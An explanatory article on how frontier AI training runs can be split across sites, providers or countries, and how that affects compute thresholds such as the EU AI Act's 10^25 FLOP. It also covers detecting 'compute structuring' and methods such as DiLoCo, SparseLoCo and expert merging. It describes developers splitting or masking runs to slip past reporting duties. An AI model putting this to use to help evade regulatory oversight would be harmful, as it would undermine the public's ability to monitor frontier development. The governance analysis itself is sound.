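# Splitting a frontier AI training run across sites and countries to stay under compute thresholds

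## What is a compute threshold, and what does splitting a run change?

A compute threshold is an amount of computing, or of computing capacity, above which a legal duty or ban applies. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train a general-purpose AI model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Governments began to write such thresholds in 2023, when developers still trained most large models in a single data centre. Developers can now train one model across several data centres, which may belong to different companies or be in different countries. The effect of splitting a run in this way depends on what the threshold measures.

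### The unit of account

The models that these laws address consist of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Roughly, a language model takes in text as tokens, each about the length of a word or part of one, and predicts the next token. The computer then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments turn random numbers into a working model. The result is a file of weights, which a developer can send to another building and load on other machines to continue training.

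Lawmakers measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a decimal point. An article from the Institute for Law & AI, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second, a separate quantity, would then be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip capable of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate one chip would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold, so developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models use tens of thousands of chips at once.

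For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total before anyone switches on a machine:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the computer works out the correction. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. This gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly 1/130 of the threshold. The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds of use, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. It expects either estimate to be accurate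 to within 30%, and neither formula includes the location of the chips.

### Why regulators count compute at all

Regulators care mainly about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer knows N and D when it plans a run, months before there is anything to evaluate. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Heim and Koessler add that compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. They also judge the threshold hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute will generally end up with a weaker and less risky model. That seems right for a developer who reduces its total compute, but it does not apply to one who uses the full amount in several places.

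Compute is also easier to detect than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one high-performance cluster, inside a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. An authority has a fair chance of knowing about such a building. Splitting a run makes the training less visible, but compute is still linked to capability, because the new training methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*).

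Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability, and it has become a less reliable one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, so the models that fit under a fixed threshold keep getting more capable. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that developers now also gain capability from machine-made training data and from letting a model reason for longer when it answers. This makes capability less closely tied to the compute used in the first big training stage.

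For these reasons, most writers want a threshold to be a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny. The AI Act takes this approach. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption, which the developer may contest, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the leading ones. A developer who stayed under the threshold on paper could therefore still face the duties.

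### Three things a threshold can count

People use the phrase "compute threshold" for limits on three different quantities, and splitting a run affects them differently.

The AI Act's threshold applies to all the FLOP that went into a model's weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set a similar threshold at 10^26. Splitting a run across sites does not lower this total. If three sites train the small model above and each processes 1.1 trillion of the 3.3 trillion tokens, each site performs about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the total is still 7.5 × 10^22. The total is the same whether the sites work at the same time or take turns.

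However, the total depends on which stages of training a rule counts. The AI Act counts pre-training (the long first stage on general data), the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning (the later rounds that adapt a model). In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. The shift that Erben and colleagues describe has weakened that argument. If a rule leaves out a stage, the total excludes that stage's compute, whether or not the run is split across sites.

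A threshold can instead apply to the capacity of a cluster, measured in FLOP per second. Executive Order 14110 also had a threshold of this kind, which required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with fast internal networking that was capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). At full speed, a cluster with exactly that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The duty applied to companies that owned or were building such a cluster, whatever it was used to compute. Splitting matters for this kind of threshold because each site has only part of the total capacity, and may fall below a limit that the same chips would exceed in a single cluster.

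The remaining candidate is one customer's use of a cloud company, which rents out computers remotely. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies should have to verify the identity of any customer whose use passes a set number of FLOP, and report the high-risk ones to the government. The companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this figure without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues call it the customer's "compute budget". It is an upper limit on the size of any single run, because the customer may have used it for one large job or twenty small ones. If a customer divides a run between two cloud companies, each sees only part of the budget. Using two accounts at the same company has the same effect, unless the company realises that one customer controls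 both.

### Why most developers who split a run do so

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that policy debate often conflates. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the training of a model across several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the data centres were. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and no central body is in charge. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained on chips on different continents. Kryś and colleagues judged, however, that no training protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025. Most networks still had a single server that merged the updates, or an organisation that told each machine what to do.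 A regulator can contact the coordinator of a distributed run, but a fully decentralised run might not have one.

The two are technically similar. Each site trains its own copy of the model, called a replica, on its own share of the data, and the sites periodically synchronise by combining what the replicas have learned. Low-communication methods, notably Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, make synchronisation infrequent enough that ordinary internet connections may suffice.

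An inspector who finds a split run can infer little about why it was split, because developers have ordinary reasons to split training that don't involve avoiding the law. They usually distribute training to get enough electricity. In 2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A company that cannot get that much power or the building permits in one place can try to get them in several. Decentralised projects have other aims. Some want capable models that no large company owns, and some hope to train on private data that its holders would never give to a central developer. Passing a model from one developer to the next is also common, since many developers start from weights that somebody else has trained.

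### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing or altering a computing job so that no part triggers a rule that the whole would trigger. The term comes from banking. Banks in the United States have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split larger sums across days or accounts to avoid being reported. American law now treats this as an offence in itself. Egan and Heim warn that AI developers could do the same with computing. By their account, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, reports rose sharply and customers grew more evasive. If computing follows the same course, structuring will increase when enforcement does, so seeing little of it beforehand would be weak evidence that nobody is inclined to try it.

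A run can be split in parallel, with all the sites training synchronized replicas at once, or in sequence, with one account or company training for a while and then handing the weights to the next. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider the sequential form the most straightforward and economical, because the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change. Sequential splitting needs no new science, but parallel splitting does, because replicas at distant sites used to need extremely fast links. Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication methods have made parallel splitting "significantly more feasible than before", though they say they do not know how likely anyone is to attempt it. Seferis and Fist also discuss masking, in which a customer makes training look like another kind of work, without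 necessarily splitting the run.

The two forms of splitting affect different thresholds. A parallel split reduces both the capacity at each site and the use that each cloud company records. A sequential split can reduce only the recorded use, because each stage may still occupy a large cluster. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that cloud companies record how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much. A customer using compute at the pace of a frontier run stands out during the first stage, long before the total becomes large.

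Structuring is awkward to regulate because its definition includes purpose. Two companies could run identical sets of machines in the same way, one to get around a power shortage and the other to avoid a reporting duty.

### Whether the law covers a split run, and whether anyone would notice

Whether a threshold covers a split run and whether anyone can detect the run are separate questions, though discussions of splitting often treat them as one. Coverage depends on the law's wording, in particular the aggregation rule, which says which pieces of computing to add together before comparing them with the threshold, while detection depends on evidence. Either is possible without the other. If a company trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP at several sites, sells it in Europe and tells nobody, the AI Act's threshold covers the model in full, yet each site's operator may have seen only a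 modest job. But if a rule applies to a cloud customer only above a certain level of use at one provider, a company could openly buy half of what it needs from each of two providers, stay below that level at both, and break no rule even if everyone involved knew about the arrangement.

Erben and colleagues similarly divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check the figure a developer has declared, for instance by seeing whether the hardware count and the 6ND estimate agree. The second is to make sure that no run goes undeclared, by protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Splitting a run complicates the first task only a little, because a developer who declares the run can list every site. It makes the second much harder, since monitoring large clusters can miss a run that uses several smaller ones.

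Researchers disagree about how much splitting a run hinders detection, and much of the disagreement is about whether cloud companies will share information about large jobs. Seferis and Fist find detection "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult without such sharing, and in 2025 they thought that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. Egan and Heim had already noted that American antitrust law may restrict what competing cloud companies can tell each other.

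*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Under a law like the AI Act, the developer of such a run would still have every duty triggered by the model's total compute.

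## How can distant sites train one model together?

Distant sites can train one model together if the links between them can carry the data they need to exchange. Most methods start from data parallelism, which developers use to spread training over many chips in a single data centre, and reduce how often the sites send data or how much they send.

### Ordinary training and its need for fast links

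In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own batch of text. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how quickly the prediction error rises or falls as that weight increases. The groups average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical. The result is the same as processing all the batches on one machine, but the groups must exchange gradients at every step.

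A gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters. At 2 bytes per number, the gradient of a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. One exchange over a link of 1 gigabit per second, about the speed of a good office connection, takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds of computing, sites that exchange at every step compute for only 10 of every 170 seconds and spend about 94% of their time waiting. Exchanging once every 500 steps gives them 5,000 seconds of computing between exchanges and cuts the waiting to about 3%.

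Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, simulated how fast the links between sites would have to be for chips to spend 95% of their time computing. Ordinary data parallelism needed about 100 Gbit/s for a model with 1 billion parameters and 300 Gbit/s for one with 100 billion. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers also divide its layers among chips, which must exchange data at every layer. The links that carry this data inside a cluster run at close to 1 terabyte per second, or 8,000 Gbit/s, according to *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024).

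Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then share the total change in that copy's weights. Sites cannot simply exchange gradients less often, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes near the current weights, and copies that have trained apart no longer have the same weights.

### DiLoCo step by step

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that most later work builds on. It uses two optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. An inner optimiser works within each site, and an outer one combines the sites' results.

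A round begins when each of k replicas loads the same shared weights, written θ. Replica i then trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Its inner optimiser is AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the size of each change. After H steps the replica has new weights θᵢ, and its site sends the difference between old and new:

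Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

A central server, or the sites among themselves, then average the k differences:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

Like a gradient, Δ has one number per weight, and the outer optimiser treats it as a gradient. It applies Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds:

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here m, which starts at zero, is the accumulated movement, β sets how much of it carries over, and α sets the step size. Douillard and colleagues chose α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. Every replica then loads the new θ, and the next round begins.

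Suppose a single weight starts at 1.00 and two replicas train it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92, while momentum brings it to about 0.89. If the next round also gives an average difference of 0.08, the weight falls by a further 0.15, because both rounds move it in the same direction. When replicas move the weight in opposite directions, their differences cancel and the shared weight hardly changes.

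Each replica keeps its own AdamW running averages from one round to the next, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes, and the sites do not exchange them. These averages take up twice as much memory as the weights, so sending them too would triple the size of the message.

DiLoCo is ordinary data parallelism when the number of inner steps per round, H, is 1 and the inner optimiser is plain gradient descent. When H is so large that a single round lasts for the entire run, DiLoCo amounts to training several models separately and merging them once at the end. There is no mathematical cutoff between these extremes at which one training run becomes several.

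### Why averaging works

Averaging the weights of two neural networks often produces a network that doesn't work, because two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order. A given weight may then have one role in the first network and an unrelated role in the second.

Starting from the same weights largely removes this problem. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) describes a test with two small networks that recognised handwritten digits, each trained on different data. Their average performed badly when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same ones, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. A plausible explanation is that matching units in the two networks keep roughly the same roles, so averaging preserves what both networks learned and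 reduces the effect of peculiarities in each one's data.

That paper introduced federated averaging, a method for training a shared model on many mobile phones without collecting their owners' data. Each phone trains for a while, and a server averages the results. DiLoCo applies the same scheme to a few large clusters, using AdamW to train within each cluster and momentum to update the shared model from the averaged results. The version for data centres is known as local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure. Stich proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (2018) that local SGD can match ordinary training on convex problems, whose error has the shape of a single bowl. For a run of T steps, the workers can cut the number of exchanges by a factor of up to √T, which is 1,000 for a run of a million steps.

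Training a language model is a non-convex problem. If each set of weights is a position on a landscape and the model's error is the height, the landscape has many valleys. Averaging the weights of two models in the same valley gives a model that also has low error, but if a ridge separates them, the average can be useless. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pre-trained starting point the single most important condition for keeping models in one valley.

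However, starting from the same weights does not guarantee that two networks will blend well. *Model soups* (2022) cites an experiment in which two image-recognition networks began with identical random weights and saw the same data in a different order. After full training, a blend of the two did no better than random guessing. Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model did blend well. DiLoCo seems to work because it merges the replicas every few hundred steps, before they can drift into separate valleys. The evidence for this is experimental, since Stich's proof does not cover landscapes with separate valleys.

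### The first experiment

In 2023 researchers had reason to doubt that the idea would carry over to language models, because an earlier study of image recognition had concluded that local SGD struggled at scale. Douillard and colleagues, who discuss that study, tested DiLoCo on language models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, using a public collection of web text.

For the main test they trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, copied it to eight replicas, and ran 128 rounds of 500 steps each. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing at random among 15. The comparison runs started from the same model:

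| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Compute and data | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, eight times the batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo slightly outperformed data parallelism with the same compute while communicating 500 times less. But in the last row, spending the same compute on one long sequence of steps gave a better model than DiLoCo did. Eight replicas working at once finish sooner, but each operation improves the model less.

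In further tests, synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Randomly discarding half of all the replicas' messages raised it by 2.1%, so a site that misses a round does little damage. Giving each replica text on different subjects made almost no difference to the final result, which matters for groups whose members hold different data. Adding replicas beyond eight helped little.

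The models in these experiments were about a thousand times smaller than the leading models of the time, and the authors wrote that their hopes for bigger models still needed testing. Later work measured how the method scales (*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, 2025) and made it more resilient to failures (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026).

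### Spreading out and shrinking the messages

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one is still as large as in data parallelism. The link is unused for most of a round, then carries the whole model while the chips sit idle. Streaming DiLoCo, the 2025 version by Douillard and colleagues, makes three changes to address this.

It divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronises them in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the sites exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each weight still goes 100 steps between synchronisations, but the link never carries the whole model at once. Splitting a 24-layer model into three-layer fragments cuts the peak load by a factor of eight.

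The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined fragment arrives a few steps later, each replica's own copy has already moved on, so the replica blends the two:

new fragment = a × (own copy) + (1 − a) × (combined copy)

With a = 0.5 this is a simple average. The team found that a delay of up to ten steps raised the error by less than 0.2%. The chips can therefore keep running over a slow connection, as long as the message arrives within ten steps.

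The remaining change is quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer digits. The sites send each difference as a 4-bit number, which can take only 16 values, and add up the received differences at the usual 32-bit precision. In experiments, this caused no observed loss of quality. One likely reason is that rounding errors in different weights and rounds are largely independent and tend to cancel.

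The Streaming DiLoCo paper tested the combination on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens with two replicas. Data parallelism would have exchanged 4,418 terabytes between the sites, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, or 400 times less. Synchronising every 100 steps cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and using shorter numbers cut it by another factor of four. Both methods ended with the same prediction error. The paper calculates that over a 1 Gbit/s link, the run would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism and just under nine with Streaming DiLoCo. In its simulations, links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s were enough even for a model with 100 billion parameters, but the simulator ignored limits on the connections inside each site. The largest model actually trained had 4 billion parameters and used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the European threshold.

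Sites can shrink the messages further through sparsification, which means sending only some of the numbers. Douillard and colleagues had tried this and found it clearly worse than quantisation. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, got it to work with a method they call SparseLoCo. Each replica sends only the largest few per cent of its changes, but keeps a record e of everything it has not sent:

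e ← βe + Δᵢ

s = Q(Top-k(e))

e ← e − s

Top-k picks the k largest entries (this k is not the number of replicas), Q rounds them to 2 bits, and s is the message. With this method, called error feedback, a change too small to send in one round stays in the record. If later rounds push the same weight in the same direction, the recorded change grows until it is among the k largest and the replica sends it.

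The record resembles momentum, because it also accumulates movement over several rounds. Sarfi and colleagues found that using both together gave poor results, so they removed DiLoCo's outer momentum and let the record take its place. They compared the methods on a model with 512 million parameters, with eight replicas and, for the two low-communication methods, 15 steps between synchronisations:

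| Method | Size of each message | Number of synchronisations | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of changes | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of changes | 5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo at 3.12% sent nearly 900 times less data in total than data parallelism, and its error was within 0.01 of data parallelism's. It synchronised every 15 steps, much more often than in the DiLoCo experiments, so the extra exchanges partly offset the saving from smaller messages. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports using SparseLoCo on a 72-billion-parameter model.

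*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the requirement that replicas return to exactly the same weights. The replicas mix their weights only approximately, and the method keeps the differences between them small. This shortens waiting times and makes training less sensitive to failed connections. During training, the model may therefore exist as a group of nearly identical sets of weights rather than a single set.

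### Splitting the layers between sites

Every method described so far requires each site to hold the whole model. A data centre can do this, but someone with one graphics card can't. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each participant a few of the model's layers. The first participant processes a batch of text and sends the results, called activations, to the participant holding the next layers, and this continues through the last layer. Corrections then pass back through the participants in reverse order.

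Sites that each hold some of a model's layers must communicate at every training step. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) showed that doing this over the internet becomes easier as models grow. If a layer multiplies two n × n matrices, the arithmetic grows with n³ but the data to be sent grows only with n². Doubling n means eight times as much computing and four times as much traffic, so the link has twice as long to carry each gigabit. In the paper's tests on a 0.5 Gbit/s connection, chips were busy 18% of the time with the layers of a small model and 82% with layers as wide as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Adding a delay of 100 milliseconds, typical of traffic between continents, reduced these figures to about 3% and 60%.

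A fixed pipeline stops when any participant drops out. In SWARM, several participants hold each group of layers, and each batch goes to whichever of them is free, with faster machines getting more work. Participants switch groups when another group runs short of machines. Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model this way for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud chips that the provider could withdraw at any time, and its error fell much as in a conventional run. But the model was designed for slow links. Many of its layers shared the same weights, so it had 1 billion parameters but needed as much computing as a model with 13 billion. With ordinary layers, the pipeline ran at less than half the speed that perfect connections would have allowed.

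Compressing activations is harder than compressing weight changes, because errors introduced at one layer build up in the layers after it. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, a paper from the company Pluralis Research, found a way to avoid the errors altogether. Points on a flat sheet of paper in a room need only two coordinates instead of three, once everyone knows where the sheet is. Similarly, the authors constrain certain weights so that the activations, which may be lists of thousands of numbers, always lie in a much smaller space that all participants know. If x is such a list and the columns of the matrix U describe the small space, the sender transmits c and the receiver recovers x exactly:

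c = Uᵀx

x = Uc

One part of the activations depends on the tokens in the text and does not fit into the small space. Every participant therefore stores a fixed table for it, and the sender subtracts that part before compressing. The paper reports up to 100 times less traffic and training over connections of 80 megabits per second, an ordinary household speed. It also reports training a model with 8 billion parameters whose layers were spread across four regions of the world, with error falling as fast as it did over data-centre links. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes decentralised pipeline training as now well established, citing this compression method and a public run that used it.

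The two families of methods leave different evidence for a regulator. In a DiLoCo run, every site has a complete, usable copy of the model after each full synchronisation. In a pipeline run, a participant may hold only a few layers, which are useless on their own, and may not be able to tell how large the whole model is.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, such as math or programming problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This stage is easier to divide among distant sites than pre-training, because much of its computing goes into producing the attempts, and sites can do that without exchanging data.

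A site that generates attempts also sends back little data, because it returns text and scores instead of a number for every parameter in the model. If each token takes 4 bytes and the probability the model gave it takes another 4, an attempt of 10,000 tokens is 80 kilobytes, and a 1 Gbit/s link can carry about 1,500 attempts a second. The site also needs a fresh copy of the weights from time to time. For the 10-billion-parameter model above, receiving one takes 160 seconds, during which the site can keep generating with the copy it has.

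The attempts that reach the trainer therefore come from slightly old weights. Trainers can correct for this by comparing the probability that the current model gives a token with the probability that the old one gave it:

r = p(current) / p(old)

If the old weights gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current weights give it 0.30, then r is 1.5, and the token counts one and a half times as much in the update because the current model would produce it more often. Trainers usually cap r so that a few unusual tokens cannot dominate the update. When the copy is very old, many ratios are far from 1 and the attempts give little information about the current model. The generating sites therefore need fairly recent weights, but they do not have to synchronize at every update. Training this way is called asynchronous reinforcement learning.

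Pre-training has no such division of labour, because the text already exists and nearly all the work is calculating changes to the weights. Each site therefore produces an update as large as the model unless it compresses the update. The updating stage of reinforcement learning has the same problem, so it still needs either a single cluster or one of the methods described above.

A site that only generates attempts doesn't calculate corrections, so it performs about two operations per parameter per token instead of the six in C ≈ 6ND. Counting only the compute used for weight updates would miss this work. Generating a trillion tokens of attempts with a 10-billion-parameter model, for example, would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

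### Training parts separately and joining them later

Some methods need no synchronisation for most of the training. They generally use a mixture of experts. In this type of model, parts of each layer exist in several versions, called experts, and a small component called a router selects which experts process each token.

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia, with no contact between them. They then combined the three copies and the original into one mixture of four experts, averaged the weights the experts shared, and trained it on another 80 billion tokens to teach the router which expert to use. About 85% of the new tokens therefore went into training the copies separately. An older method,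 Branch-Train-Merge, kept the copies separate and only averaged their predictions.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes the joint training stage. It is designed for organisations such as hospitals that cannot share their data. Everyone starts from the same public model, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each owner then trains an expert on its own data, 50 billion tokens in the experiment, alongside a frozen copy of the public model. This common reference lets the experts work together in one model even if their owners have never been in contact. In a test with four experts, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 without this step. The complete method scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for a mixture trained jointly on all the data with the same compute, and 51.5 for one trained with twice as much.

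This approach also extends to the later stages of training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) gave expert models in mathematics and code their own extra pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and expert models in tool use and safety their own fine-tuning. The merged model scored 49.1 across a range of tests, compared with 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything. Averaging the weights instead gave 6.5, far below the 31.3 of the model the experts started from, which is consistent with models drifting into separate valleys after training apart for so long. The paper notes that the experts can train on different hardware and at different times.

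FlexOlmo's design makes it hard to define a single training run. If a run is all the computation that sets a model's weights, FlexOlmo's run includes training on the public model's trillion tokens and on every expert's tokens. But each owner may know only about its own part, and nobody has to plan the whole in advance. Users can also remove any expert without further training. Seven optional experts allow 128 combinations, each arguably a separate model, and all of them use the compute spent on the same public model. A regulator would have to decide whether an expert trained a year later belongs to the original run, and whose compute total it counts toward.

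*DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also makes it less clear what counts as one model, because it builds a system from interchangeable modules of several layers each. A path through the modules forms a small working model. For instance, two modules at one level and two at the next give four paths, and each module belongs to two of them. Every site trains one path on documents suited to that path, and sites whose paths share a module use DiLoCo to synchronise it every few hundred steps.

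The team trained 256 paths of 150 million parameters each. Together they matched a conventional model with 1.3 billion parameters in 45% less time, though with 32 times as many chips in total. Nobody assembles the full system in one place, in training or in use, and each piece of text passes through only one path at a time. If a regulator treats a single path as the model, that path's own training used only a small part of the total compute, but its weights also reflect the training of every other path that shares a module with it.

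## What does a split run lose in quality and speed?

Splitting a run across distant sites can have three drawbacks. Chips may sit idle waiting for data from another site. Replicas that train separately may make less progress per operation than chips that combine their gradients at every step. Slow links and small machines can also limit the size of the model.

Waiting makes a split run longer but doesn't add to the training compute counted toward a threshold, because idle chips perform no FLOP. Poor learning does add to it, because the developer has to perform more FLOP to get an equally good model.

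### Learning less from each operation

The most systematic measurements come from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, a study by Google researchers. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter. They trained each model with ordinary data parallelism and then with DiLoCo, using one, two, four or eight replicas that synchronised every 30 steps. For every combination, they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. Runs of the same model size processed the same number of tokens and so used the same compute, which means any gap in prediction error reflects how much the model learned per FLOP.

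| Parameters | Error with data parallelism | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model gets larger. The researchers then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings extrapolated from the smaller models. The error was about 0.2% lower than in ordinary training with two replicas, and about 0.3% higher with four. They did not try eight replicas at these sizes. Each run of the 10-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/800 of the European threshold, so applying the trend to frontier training is an extrapolation.

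Two replicas can beat ordinary training because DiLoCo's outer momentum step helps by itself. DiLoCo with a single replica, which splits nothing, also beat data parallelism at every model size, and a developer with one large site could use it too. Compared with single-replica DiLoCo, two replicas only tied at 10 billion parameters, and eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters had an error 1.5% higher, rather than the 1.1% measured against data parallelism.

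Most of these models were trained on little text by current standards. The small model in the European Commission's worked example was trained on nearly 900 tokens per parameter. When the Google researchers repeated some runs with 4 and 16 times as much text and up to four replicas, the pattern hardly changed.

### From error to compute

Gaps of 1% or 2% sound negligible, but prediction error falls very slowly as compute rises. In the study's fit for ordinary training, the error L depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

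L ∝ N^(−0.095)

With 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², so compute grows with the square of N and

L ∝ C^(−0.048)

Doubling the compute then lowers the error by only about 3%. A developer would need about 2.2 times the compute to undo the eight-replica penalty for the 35-million-parameter model, and about 1.25 times for the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that going from one replica to eight reduces performance as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. By the same estimate, 10,000 replicas would "naively" need six times the FLOP of a single site to reach the same performance. The figure of six comes from applying the factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in replicas. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43, the result is 1.5^4.43,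 or roughly 6.

The estimate for eight replicas is reasonable, but the one for 10,000 is weak. The Google study tested at most eight replicas, so the calculation extrapolates more than a thousandfold beyond the data. The result is also very sensitive to the eight-replica figure. If that figure is 1.25, as the 2.4-billion-parameter model implies, it would grow to only about 2.7 at 10,000 replicas. The study's formula for the joint effect of model size and replica count gives about 1.6 at eight replicas and almost 9 at 10,000.

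That formula also assumes that the percentage penalty for a given number of replicas is the same at every model size, but in the table the penalty shrinks as models grow. The researchers fitted four candidate formulas to the smaller models and used them to predict the 2.4-billion-parameter results, and this one was the least accurate. They left finding the right formula as an open problem.

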